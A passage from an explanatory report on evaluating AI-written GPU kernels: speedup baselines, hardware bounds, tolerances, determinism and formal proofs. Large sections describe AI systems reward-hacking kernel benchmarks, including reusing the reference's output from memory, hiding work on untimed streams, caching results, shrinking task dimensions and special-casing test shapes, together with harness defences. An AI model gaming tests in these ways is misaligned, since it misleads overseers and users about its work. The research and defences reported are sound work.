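| Locked at 1,500 MHz on NVIDIA's site (for most problems) | SOL-ExecBench's | 4.47 |
| Up to 1,965 MHz on Amazon's GPUs | SOL-ExecBench's | 5.30 |
| Up to 1,965 MHz on Amazon's GPUs | `torch.compile` | 11.2 |

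The second figure is higher than the first because it divides the benchmark's published baseline times by times that Amazon measured at a higher clock speed. The third is about twice the second because `torch.compile` is a slower baseline. The kernels are the same in all three rows, and Amazon uses the basis that gives the lowest figure for its main result.

### Hardware bounds

Some speedups are physically impossible, and a short calculation can show it. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and the GPU has a maximum speed for each. Even if it does both at the same time, the kernel can't finish before the slower of the two:

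$$T_{\text{bound}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

SOL-ExecBench calculates this bound for every problem and calls it the "speed of light".

ReLU does very little arithmetic, so the time it needs depends on memory. The test input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 1.61 billion. At 4 bytes each, that is 6.44 gigabytes. The kernel has to read all of it and write an output of the same size, which makes 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 GPU in the *KernelBench-Verified* tests can move 4.8 terabytes per second:

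$$\frac{12.9 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{4.8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 2.7\ \text{ms}$$

A kernel that takes 2.7 ms would be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took about a second. The Scaling Intelligence Lab measured PyTorch at about 7 ms on an H100. That GPU's memory is slower, and a kernel that does all the work needs at least 3.8 ms on it, so the speedup there could not exceed about 1.8.

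Arithmetic usually limits how fast a large matrix multiplication can run. The lab's example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 ms, but the 137 billion operations take at least 0.138 ms, so any measured time below 0.138 ms should raise suspicion.

Calculating the bound for a whole network is harder. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) found in *SOLAR* that a language model asked for the bound directly got it right for only 19 of KernelBench's 50 complete networks. Their tool instead has a language model translate the program into simple loops, runs both versions to compare the outputs, and counts the operations and bytes with ordinary code.

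The count also has to allow for fusion. In one of their examples, two consecutive matrix multiplications move 2.03 megabytes if the GPU writes the intermediate result to memory, and 0.99 megabytes if it doesn't. Fusing them lowers the bound from 1.00 to 0.82 µs. A bound that ignored fusion could therefore make a legitimate kernel look impossibly fast.

A kernel can beat the bound without cheating. SOL-ExecBench's bounds depend on the shapes of the inputs and not their values, so a kernel might beat them by saving work when the data has a special structure. Hari and colleagues add that a kernel using 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic can beat a bound calculated for 32-bit numbers. Lin and colleagues treat any result that beats the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

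A believable time doesn't prove that a kernel did the work either. Agarwal and colleagues found two faulty softmax kernels among their own results. One scored 283×, which made them suspicious because softmax is limited by memory speed. It had written only 0.3% of its output. The other scored a modest 1.741×, and for two days they considered it their best result. It had applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Both had passed the standard test because the correct outputs were so small that even all zeros would have been within the tolerance.

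The bound also shows how much room for improvement is left. SOL-ExecBench's score combines it with the baseline:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{bound}}}{(T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{bound}}) + (T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{bound}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the lower bound on runtime scores 1. With a bound of 50 µs and a baseline of 100 µs, a kernel that takes 75 µs scores 0.67. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, speedup over the PyTorch reference had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to the bound. Some kernels were ten times as fast as the reference but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

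### What to ask of a reported speedup

A reader should expect a report of a speedup to include:

- **Both times:** The times themselves as well as their ratio, with the GPU model, its clock setting, the input shapes and the number format.
- **The timing method:** How the code waits for the GPU and clears the cache, how many warm-up and timed runs it uses, and whether anyone timed the winning kernel again.
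- **The baseline:** Its code, software version and settings, including TF32. It should be the fastest version that a user could easily run, at a precision that the task accepts.
- **The hardware bound:** How close the new time is to it, with an explanation if the kernel beats it.
- **Hidden tests:** Correct results on inputs that the AI system did not know about, including negative numbers, and on repeated calls.
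- **Failures and slowdowns:** How many problems the average leaves out, and how many kernels were slower than the baseline. *CompoundingKernel* reports two of these among its 209 problems.
- **Memory use:** Whether the kernel needs more memory than the baseline, as 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels did in *KernelBench-Verified*.
- **A control:** The result of putting a kernel known to be good through the same procedure. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors during their project, and this check caught four of them.

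## AI-written kernels whose speedups were not real

The best-known false speedups in AI-written kernels came from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, in February 2025. People outside the company exposed them within days by running the published kernels.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA and then tries to make it faster. The system uses several language models in the usual loop of writing, testing and timing. Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025).

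The median speedup was much smaller, at 1.34 over all 250 KernelBench problems and 1.52 over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch. The large speedups came from a minority of kernels. These deserved the most suspicion, because a search that keeps the fastest result also keeps any kernel that gets a fast time by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Outside users reran one of the kernels and found it slower than the baseline. Whether it gave the right answer depended on whether it ran before or after the PyTorch reference. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in KernelBench's test that has this effect. The test ran the reference first, and the new kernel's output could then be placed in the memory the reference had just used. Suppose the right answer is 4, 7, 9 and the new kernel writes only the 4. The 7 and the 9 are still in memory from the reference,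 so the kernel passes. If the new kernel runs first, the 7 and the 9 are missing and it fails.

Sakana admitted the problem and apologized. Its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared this to the system marking its own homework. Lange and colleagues amended their report to credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to find the exploit. They wrote that it occurred in "a small percentage of cases", while the company's statement had said "a number of cases", and neither gives a count. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes a preliminary estimate that the real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

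Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already described a similar exploit. METR's staff read through AI-written solutions, removed one that was "way too fast", and concluded that it had probably picked up the reference's answer from reused memory. Halfacree reported at the time of the announcement that Sakana, too, had already thrown out some early results because they reused PyTorch's output. Lange and colleagues also wrote that they had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for "exploitative/trivial" code.

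A person reading such a kernel might notice that it leaves part of its output unwritten. But this would look like an ordinary bug, and because the test passed, the reader would have reason to think they had misunderstood the code. They would also need to know how the test used memory to see why the kernel passed, whereas running the two versions in the opposite order did not require that knowledge.

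### Flawed tasks and robust-kbench

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, followed in September 2025. With newer language models, the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on the 200 problems in KernelBench's first two levels. When the researchers left out flawed problems, the average fell to 1.49. They looked for four kinds of flaw:

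- All the outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer.
- The outputs barely change when the inputs or the network's weights change.
- The outputs are nearly uniform along one dimension.
- The PyTorch code is wasteful, in the judgment of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Most of these criteria follow METR, which had removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 problems. Sakana's longer list covers 88 of the 200 problems. It includes 62 of them only because the language model labeled the baseline wasteful, and some of those labels were wrong, as noted earlier.

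The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects both cheating and correct kernels that had a slow baseline to beat. If both figures are arithmetic means over every problem, the 88 flawed problems averaged about 5.2. A few extreme results can account for much of that average, and the paper reports two.

One kernel correctly multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch. As in the original KernelBench experiments, the speedup comes from scaling each row instead of building the diagonal matrix, which anyone can see by reading the two programs side by side. The speedup is real, but a person could get most of it by rewriting one line of PyTorch.

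The printed code also contains a mistake that the benchmark missed. According to a comment, the kernel writes only inside the matrix, but it also writes zeros past the edges. This does no harm when the matrix divides evenly into the kernel's blocks of 8 rows and 128 columns. If the matrix had 100 columns, some of those zeros would land at the start of the next row and could overwrite correct results.

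The other printed kernel scored a speedup of 124. Its task starts with a 3D convolution, averages the result over all channels, and later applies softmax across the single channel that is left. Softmax of a single number is always 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x} = 1$$

The remaining steps turn this 1 into tanh(1), about 0.76, times a fixed scaling factor. The kernel writes that constant everywhere, whatever the input. As with the problems whose answer is always zero, the output matches the reference for ordinary numbers, but the kernel does not help anyone who wants a faster convolution.

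A reader skimming this kernel could easily miss the shortcut, because the source still contains the full convolution in dozens of lines of nested loops. Nothing uses the loops' result, so the compiler can delete them. A comment near the end reveals the shortcut by explaining that softmax of a single value is always 1. The researchers' filters flag the problem without anyone reading the code, because the kernel's output doesn't depend on its input.

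These two kernels alone would add 0.87 to an average over 200 problems. The original report gave diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions as its examples of speedups of 50 or more.

In KernelBench v0.1, the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired flawed tasks where they could, such as by rearranging those that applied softmax after a global average, and replaced only the tasks they could not fix. METR had also flagged redundant operations, but the lab kept some of them because they also occur in real programs. A kernel can therefore still achieve a large speedup by removing redundant operations, and readers of the results have to decide whether that redundancy is realistic.

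The revised Sakana paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several sets of weights and several input shapes, and times it in more than one way. Its tasks come from ResNet-18, Llama and a small image classifier, and some include the backward pass that training needs. The system's kernels for the forward pass were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark, with smaller gains for the backward pass.

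The kernels for layer normalization and for a linear layer with ReLU lost performance on shapes that the system had not optimized for, but a kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage.

### Ways to get a false score

Researchers have recorded similar behavior in many other systems. The kinds differ in how visible they are in the code:

| Behavior | What happens | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
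| Reusing the reference's answer | The kernel computes little or nothing, and the test reads PyTorch's earlier result | Perhaps, but it looks like a bug |
| Falling back on a library | PyTorch does the work that the task assigned to a new kernel | Yes |
| Recognizing the test | The code takes a shortcut for the exact input shape in the test | Yes |
| Changing the task | The code uses smaller dimensions than the reference | Yes, with the reference at hand |
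| Storing results | The code returns an earlier answer instead of computing a new one | Usually |
| Hiding work from the timer | Part of the work falls outside the measured interval | Only with knowledge of the timing code |

A program can include a real CUDA kernel and still rely on a library for the computation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack that its researchers saw. In one, PyTorch computed a whole recurrent network and the custom kernel only copied the result. In others, the program ran a kernel and ignored its output, or defined one and never called it. A reviewer who read only the CUDA code might find nothing wrong with it. Tracing the returned value back through the surrounding Python shows which operation produced it.

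GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut was just as visible in the code, which contained the exact dimensions of the test input. *KernelBench-Verified* considers the hack deliberate because the code handled every other shape properly.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3 to write faster kernels, but it also changed tasks, stored results and hid work. Some of its code reduced the batch size or other dimensions that the task had fixed. Some stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned it when another input appeared at the same address. A reused result should fail the correctness check when the data has changed, but a few of these kernels passed because the old and new outputs differed by less than the tolerance.

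Hiding work from the timer was much more common. The test timed only the main stream, and the model learned to run work on additional ones. Extra streams are a normal way to make GPU programs faster, so using them doesn't show that a kernel is cheating. A reader would have to compare the kernel with the timing code to notice that the test didn't wait for every stream. The researchers discovered this during training, and warn that detecting such hacks often takes careful human inspection.

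Lin and colleagues describe a case from SOL-ExecBench that is even harder to spot. An AI agent's code did not pass the right stream to its kernel, so the timed runs did no work. The output was still correct because the kernel had already filled it during a preparatory run. To catch this, a reader would have to notice that the code was missing a step. An honest programmer could make the same mistake, so the result alone doesn't show whether the agent was trying to cheat.

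### How training encourages it

Systems such as CUDA-L1 use the test result as a training signal as well as a way to choose kernels. A loophole then affects what the model learns to write. Baronio and colleagues, from Stanford and the company Cognition AI, trained their model, Kevin, with this score for each correct kernel:

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

An incorrect kernel scores 0. If the model copies the PyTorch reference, the kernel is correct and matches the baseline's speed, so it scores 1.3. An original kernel that is correct but takes twice as long as PyTorch scores only 0.8.

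The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of 16 answers copies the reference and the other 15 are real attempts that fail, the copy scores almost four standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces copying. A model that can rarely write a correct kernel has few other successful answers to learn from.

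In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference. Sometimes it wrapped a broken CUDA kernel in code that switched to PyTorch after an error. They moved to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but on problems with several steps it wrote CUDA for operations that need little compute, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

This counted as a hack because the task asked for CUDA kernels throughout. Anyone who knew that rule could see the violation in the code.

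### How often it happens

In CUDA-L1's early training, 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited the streams loophole, which raised the apparent overall speedup to 18x. With the timing fixed and other safeguards added, *CUDA-L1* reports an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. The average is still higher than the speedup on at least three quarters of the problems. It also still includes large gains over wasteful baselines, such as a 64x speedup on the diagonal matrix task.

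In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied 182,798 submissions by people and AI agents to three public competitions for AMD kernels over 32 days. The evaluation code was public. Before the researchers installed KernelGuard, a system for detecting hacks, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.4%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were.

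*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines reward hacking more broadly, as any optimization that improves the code's score on public tests without improving its score on separate tasks the agents had not seen. The agents could measure their code only on the public tests. The study covers three frontier models in five agent configurations.

The resulting shares range from under 1% to almost three quarters:

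| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | Kernels that hid work from the timer in early training | 32.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | AI agents' submissions rejected for cheating | 14.5% |
| Baslak and colleagues | Hacked competition entries before KernelGuard | 3.45% |
| Baslak and colleagues | Hacked competition entries after KernelGuard | 0.37% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | KernelBench optimizations with gains only on the public tests | 73.8% |

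These figures do not show that one system is more dishonest than another. The 73.8% can include kernels that suit only the public tests by accident, much like the layer normalization kernel in robust-kbench. The competition figures probably miss some hacks. Some of the fall after KernelGuard may come from changes between the two periods in who took part or what they tried.

Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. In the study of self-improving agents, the share of hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. The kernel-writing loops of late 2026 often run for many rounds, which gives an agent more chances to find weaknesses in the test as well as real improvements.

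### Defenses in test harnesses

The simplest defenses close one loophole each. Baronio and colleagues run the new kernel before the reference so that it cannot reuse the reference's answer from memory. CUDA-L1 makes the timer wait for every stream, because instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the model from exploiting untimed streams. It also uses 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five. If a kernel appears more than three times as fast as the reference, CUDA-L1 times it again on another GPU of the same type, and the two results must agree within 10%.

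A repeated measurement protects against noise, but a hack that works on one GPU will usually work on the next.

Another simple check is to search the code for banned terms. Kevin's training gives a score of 0 to any kernel that contains PyTorch's neural network functions, a `try` or `except` statement, or the word `pass`. These all have ordinary uses in Python, so the rules reject some legitimate programs. This is acceptable in training, where the model can learn to avoid the banned terms, but the rules would be a poor way to judge existing code. They also catch only the kinds of cheating that people have already seen.

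Language models can look for new hacks. When a kernel's score jumps, the *CUDA-L1* researchers ask DeepSeek-R1 whether the code is exploiting the test, and show it the three most similar hacks from a database of earlier cases. It catches more than 60% of them. To limit the damage from the rest, they also cap how far a single high score can influence training. (A later section covers the language models that Sakana uses to screen kernels for errors.)

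KernelGuard combines several of these methods. It applies rules written by experts, rejects physically impossible times, and uses a language model to investigate submissions. When the model identifies a hack with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule. Baslak and colleagues chose this design because people can inspect rules and running them takes little compute, while running a language model on every submission takes a lot.

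Asking an agent to criticize its own work is less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested prompting agents to review their work at random moments or after a sudden rise in the public score. This reduced hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on a set of algorithm problems, and in some settings hacking increased.

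Kernels can also be tested as part of a complete system. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, then measures the model's accuracy, the time until its first word and the time for each later word. These times include any work the system has to wait for, even if a kernel timer would miss it. The disadvantage is that measurement noise can easily hide a real improvement in a kernel that takes up little of the total time.

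The Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after developers fix the known ones. It recommends that people carefully inspect any kernel with a high score, even with every automatic check in place. Inspecting only those kernels limits how much code people have to read. The AMD competitions received about 5,700 submissions a day, far too many to review by hand, but only a few could be near the top of the rankings.

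## When a numerically different result counts as correct

Some of the cheating kernels in CUDA-L1 passed because their stored answers differed from the right ones by less than the tolerance. But a test can't require identical outputs, because correct kernels often differ slightly from their references too.

### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but near 100 million the values it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 in this format therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the result of a longer sum depends on the order:

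```text
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Fast kernels reorder additions all the time, which usually changes the result only slightly. To add 100 numbers, a kernel might give 20 to each of five thread blocks and then combine the five partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero.

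### What a tolerance allows

The usual test compares each number a in the kernel's output with the matching number b from the reference:

$$|a - b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |b|$$

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows an error proportional to b. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed error, which is necessary when b is at or near zero. Suppose both are 0.01. If the right answer is 100, anything from 98.99 to 101.01 passes. If the right answer is 0.001, both zero and 0.01 pass, although 0.01 is ten times too large. This is how Agarwal and colleagues' softmax kernel could pass after writing only 0.3% of its output.

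The number format also matters. BF16 has only 8 significant bits, so storing a result in BF16 can change it by up to 1 part in 256, or 0.4%. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), PyTorch's standard comparison function sets the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.016 for BF16 and 0.0000013 for 32-bit floats, and the absolute tolerance (atol) to 0.00001 for both.

### Fixed, fitted and derived tolerances

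Developers can choose a tolerance in three ways:

| Tolerance | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A developer picks a number | Too loose for some inputs and too strict for others |
| Fitted | Measured errors of kernels known to be correct | Needs correct kernels for each operation first |
| Derived | A calculation from the number format and the number of additions | Depends on assumptions about rounding errors |

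Fixed tolerances can be very loose. One kernel test in vLLM, a program that serves language models, set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5. The test missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted the output for some sequences, partly because it also compared only a small part of the output. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

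In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical AI mistakes in nine kernels, and all nine passed a fixed test. One kernel left out a factor of 0.5, so it returned twice the right answer. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would catch that mistake on ordinary inputs, so how much a fixed test misses depends heavily on its tolerance.

A strict fixed tolerance can reject a correct kernel. In one of Shi's examples, the correct value was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484. The test rejected the kernel because the PyTorch reference, running in BF16, returned 0.0018158, which was wrong by 24%. The tolerance needed also depends on the input. Correct versions of one normalization kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random numbers and 0.125 on rows of very small ones.

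*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), a companion paper by Sarkar, instead fits the tolerance to correct runs, setting it at 1.5 times the error that 95% of them stay below. This raised the share of planted bugs the test caught from 73.2% to 82.4%. The test also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the earlier tolerance had rejected none.

A derived tolerance starts from the arithmetic. Each addition can introduce a small rounding error. In the worst case all the errors point the same way, and the total grows in proportion to N, the number of additions. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and the total grows more like the square root of N. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses this formula:

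$$\text{atol} \approx 4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N} \times \text{scale}$$

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers, and the scale is the typical size of the values. For a sum of 4,096 terms and a scale of 1:

$$4 \times 1.19 \times 10^{-7} \times 64 \approx 3.05 \times 10^{-5}$$

The derived tolerance is about 0.00003, roughly 330 times smaller than the common tolerance of 0.01. In the researchers' calibration, a correct kernel had an error of about 0.0000003 and a wrong one had an error of 0.0024. The derived tolerance accepts only the correct kernel, while 0.01 would accept both. The gap between the two tolerances is much narrower for BF16 outputs, because storing the result can already cause an error of 0.4%.

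The square root depends on errors averaging out. They may not if, for example, all the inputs are identical, because the same error repeats. Shi's tool, numoracle, has a mode that avoids this assumption by using worst-case limits. It calculates a separate tolerance for every output number, using a description of where the kernel rounds and to which format. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. However, someone has to write the description, and the guarantee doesn't cover a kernel that rounds anywhere the description omits.

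### The InstanceNorm bug

Even a derived tolerance can miss a wrong formula. InstanceNorm, an operation used in image networks, divides numbers by their standard deviation. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds a small constant c to the variance v. A kernel in FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, stores this value:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v + c}}$$

The kernel later recovers the variance v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − c, but the kernel computes 1/r² + c, which gives v + 2c instead of v. With PyTorch's default of c = 0.00001, a variance of 1 becomes 1.00002. This error of 0.00002 is below both 0.01 and the derived tolerance of 0.00003.

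Vu and Tan found the bug with a tool that compares kernels as exact formulas. It was one of six bugs, out of the 82 they found, whose errors were too small for a tolerance to catch. They warn that such an error could build up over millions of training steps until training fails. A reviewer could find this bug on paper by solving the definition of r for v.

### Accepted kernels inside real models

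A tolerance applies to one kernel, but users see the output of a whole model. For *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (November 2026) put 1,160 published kernels into 13 models, replacing one operation at a time. All the kernels had passed a test at KernelBench's newer thresholds of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Despite the title, the researchers did not vary the threshold, so the study doesn't show how a stricter one would change the kernels that AI systems write.

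Of 2,739 replacements, 55% changed at least one of the model's answers, but the median replacement changed only 0.07% of them. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in 94.7% of cases. When a replacement changed few answers, nearly all the changes were on inputs where the model's top two answers had nearly equal scores.

Eleven replacements lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. In the worst case, the language model Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Ordinary rounding probably doesn't explain all of these drops. With two kernels for Gemma's output layer, 840 of 1,000 questions had at least one option whose score was infinite or NaN.

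In ConvNeXT, an image model, two of three kernels for the same operation cut accuracy by about 52 points. They did so in both 32-bit and 16-bit formats. Rounding errors differ greatly between these formats, which suggests that rounding was not the cause. A reader would find few clues in the code, because all three kernels compute the same products and store them in the same places. The main visible difference is which thread index runs over the rows.

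The researchers also added random noise to the output of one operation at a time. In Gemma-4-12B, noise of up to 0.01 changed 73.6% of MMLU answers when added after one of the normalization steps, and none when added to the output layer. The same tolerance can therefore be far too loose for one operation and needlessly strict for another in the same model.

### The twelve-gate audit

A tolerance can't be used to judge every error, because some errors have no measurable size. For example, the right answer may be NaN when the kernel returns 7. The *Contract-Grade Verifier* audit, from August 2026, therefore compares outputs exactly in some of its twelve checks. These checks, called gates, are based on Veit's classes of kernel contracts.

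The audit covers 2,638 Triton kernels from the public training data of Dr. Kernel, an AI system that writes kernels. The researchers treated a kernel as accepted if the data listed a speedup for it, since there was no separate label for correctness. Two gates had nothing to examine, because the kernels don't compute gradients and came without data on hardware resources. These are the main results from the other ten:

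| What the gate requires | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| NaN and infinity appear in the same places as in the reference | 868 |
| The values are right on varied inputs, including zeros and very large numbers | 608 |
| The kernel works on other shapes | 420 |
| With 16-bit inputs, the kernel still keeps a 32-bit running total | 352 |
| Reordered additions stay within the derived tolerance | 351 |
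| Five runs give identical outputs | 126 |

Of the kernels, 62.1% failed at least one gate. The researchers also report that 39.5%, or 1,043 kernels, failed in a way that involves no tolerance, such as mishandling NaN, giving different outputs on repeated runs or crashing. Most of these failed the NaN and infinity gate. Without that gate, the share with such failures falls to 8.7% (229 kernels), and the share failing at least one gate falls to 42.9%.

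For that gate, the researchers scatter NaN and infinity through the input and check where they appear in the output. Engineers often rely on NaN as a warning that training has gone wrong, because it spreads through later calculations. If a kernel replaces it with an ordinary number, training continues on bad data.

One objection is that the audit is simply too strict, especially since a kernel's developer may never have meant it to handle NaN. The researchers reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so it should treat NaN as that module does. They also offer four pieces of evidence:

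- Seven kernels of their own passed every gate that applied to them, although they had used six of these to set the tolerances.
- Their tolerances lie between the errors of correct kernels and those of wrong ones.
- Their copy of KernelBench's test agreed with the original on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels.
- They examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 clearly broken, 8 dependent on the tolerance and 7 outside the audit's scope.

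The hand review is the most direct check on whether the paper's own gates are fair, and it confirms only about half of the disputed cases outright. The agreement with KernelBench shows that the standard test was copied faithfully, but it doesn't show that the added gates are fair.

Another of their arguments doesn't work, because a stricter test would mostly disagree with a looser one in one direction, by rejecting kernels that the looser one accepts. They say that a merely stricter test would disagree in both directions, and point out that 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's test and failed theirs, while only 14 did the reverse.

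Which percentage to use depends on what the kernel has to do. If a program already stops when it finds NaN in its data, the 8.7% is more relevant than the 39.5%. The rates also vary between collections. Among 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana's archive, 20.2% had faults unrelated to precision. Most of these faulty kernels worked only on fixed shapes, and just one returned wrong values on the varied inputs.

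### Determinism and batch invariance

A kernel can give different outputs on repeated runs if its threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The kernels that language models use to generate text rarely add this way. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits each time.

Yet the same question can get different answers, even from a model that always picks its most likely next word. The lab traces this to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. If a matrix product has 1,024 × 1,024 results and each tile covers 128 × 128 of them, there are only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. A fast kernel may then split each sum among several multiprocessors, which changes the order of the additions. It wouldn't need to split the sums for a larger batch, so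 other users' requests can affect the rounding in yours.

*CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on what else is in the batch or on the request's position in it. Most matrix kernels are not batch-invariant, so the same request can get slightly different results, each of which may be well within tolerance. These differences can still matter because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, tiny differences early in an answer can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

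Batch invariance used to be expensive. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it could force the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Developers also had to maintain a second set of kernels. Two systems from November 2026 reduce the cost by controlling how the server uses its existing fast kernels:

- *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed. This adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than double it.
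- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, fix the few values that make the server choose a different kernel for a different batch. Each word takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the servers' own deterministic modes.

Identical rounding can also matter in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model. When both used Detent's kernels, the probabilities they computed matched bit for bit, and a BF16 training run stayed stable, while the run with standard settings collapsed.

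### Anthropic's approximate top-k bug

Some operations return inexact results by design. For example, language models often sample the next word from the k most likely ones, and an approximate top-k operation finds these faster than an exact one but may miss some.

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem, which attributed the decline to three separate bugs. One was a hidden bug in the XLA compiler, which translated the approximate top-k operation incorrectly for TPUs, Google's AI chips. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

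Reading the model's source code would not have revealed a mistake that the compiler introduced. Comparing the output with an exact top-k isn't enough either, because the two can differ even when everything works. A useful test has to specify how often the approximation may miss a word, and which misses are unacceptable. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noted that the test for the compiler bug printed its outputs without checking them. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations, and in more places.

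### Proofs about rounded arithmetic

Ideally, a proof would show that a kernel's rounding error stays below a stated limit for every permitted input. Mathematicians have long known such a limit for a single sum of N products. Shi explains that in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about N × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, if nothing overflows or underflows.

The limit can't be a fixed percentage of the answer, because large terms may cancel. For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, the limit is about 36, although the right answer is 1. Shi extends this kind of calculation to whole kernels, but numoracle applies it to one set of inputs at a time. The numoracle check is still a test and does not prove anything about the GPU code.

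Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, avoid the need for a limit by proving that the kernel and the reference give exactly the same 32-bit result. Their system works in four steps:

1. A translator turns the PyTorch reference into a specification in Lean.
2. An AI agent writes a CUDA kernel, and a second translator turns it into a sequential program in Lean.
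3. An automatic solver tries to prove that the two agree. If it can't, another AI agent tries to write the proof.
4. VerCors, a separate verification tool, checks the kernel for memory errors and data races.

Functions such as the exponential are difficult to handle because Lean has no exact model of how a GPU rounds them. The system treats the exponential as an unknown function that PyTorch and the kernel share. The proof therefore assumes that both compute it identically, which might not hold if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. When GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's faster, approximate exponential, the system treated it as a different function and could not complete the proof.

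The system proved equality for all 30 of the KernelBench problems the researchers chose when it used Claude Opus 5, and for 18 when it used GPT-5.6 Terra. The kernels also passed the VerCors checks in 22 cases with Opus 5 and 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

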